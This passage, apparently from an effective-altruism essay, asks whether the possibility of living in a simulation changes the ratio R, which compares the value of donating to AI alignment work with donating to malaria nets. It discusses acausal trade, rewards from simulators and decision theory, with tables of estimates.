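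Several people who replied to Davidson doubted that simulators would use simulations this way. One pointed out that no decision theory is well enough established for us to be confident that acausal trade happens. Davidson thinks that trade based on simulations could work even under causal decision theory, and that only some powerful agents need to take part. The same critic worried about free-riding, since nobody can simulate every civilisation and some would accept benefits without providing any. Davidson answered that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each should be simulated about a million times, and civilisations could reward only those that reward others.

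Other replies pointed out that simulators might run their simulations too late for trade to matter, or choose the most entertaining outcomes, which would reveal little about how real civilisations behave. People also produce much useful information that they never sell.

Simulators might instead want to learn how to survive. A participant in *The simulation argument and human extinction* (2013), an online discussion, suggested that a civilisation could run many simulations of its ancestors to see what the ones that avoid disaster have in common. But the simulators may learn as much from a failure as from a success, so this possibility gives the donor little reason to choose alignment work. Tomasik also compares the value of one simulation among many to the value of one answer in a survey of 5,000 people, and notes that we might not want to help simulators whose values conflict with ours.

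### Rewards from a larger universe

Matolcsi considers whether we should act as though we aren't in a simulation, because people outside a simulation could settle a whole universe, whereas simulated people could expect a few planets at most. He calls this Pascal's wager in reverse, since the gods (here, the simulators) almost certainly exist but more is at stake if they don't.

He doubts the conclusion, because the simulators' universe could be vastly larger than ours. If it were a trillion times as large and they gave us a billionth of it, we would receive 1,000 times as much as our universe contains. The limit of doubling would also no longer apply, because it assumed that the simulators' resources were similar to ours.

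It is hard to know what would earn the reward. Under Matolcsi's scheme for rewarding AIs that spare humans, the simulators are testing the AI and may not expect anything from the people. His best guess is that they want us to follow ordinary morality. He also suggests being especially kind to young AI systems, whose descendants might be running the simulation. Simulators who reward generosity to the poor would favour nets, while those who reward a civilisation for using its universe well would favour alignment work. A donor who finds these equally likely, with equal rewards, has no reason to change R. Matolcsi tentatively concludes that living in a simulation shouldn't affect what we do, though he finds it a little suspicious that the existence of gods would make no practical difference.

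Kind simulators might also give everyone who dies a happy afterlife. Death would then be less bad, but this applies to children who die of malaria as much as to people an AI kills, so it gives no reason to prefer either cause.

### The effect on R

Simulations enormously reduce the largest values of R for donors who follow EDT or who count their possible locations in a way that favours worlds with many copies of themselves.

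| Future lives | No simulations | s = 10^−15 | s = 10^−6 | s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 55 million | 55 million | 4.1 million | 440 |
| 10^30 | 5.5 × 10^20 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 4.4 million | 440 |

Alignment work is still the better choice in every case. But unless simulations are extremely rare, a donor who expects 10^30 future lives no longer has a much higher R than one who expects 10^17.

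The donor whose R was 550 expects humanity to stay on Earth, where it would have little computing power for simulations, so R stays near 550 unless other civilisations simulate us. With 1,000 simulated copies for every real Earth, R falls to about 4.9 if all the simulations continue past the point of a possible takeover, and to 0.55 if they all stop before it. For a donor who counts only people alive now, R is between 0 and 4.4, depending on how many simulations continue past that point. A donor who follows CDT and is confident of being on the real Earth should keep their original R.
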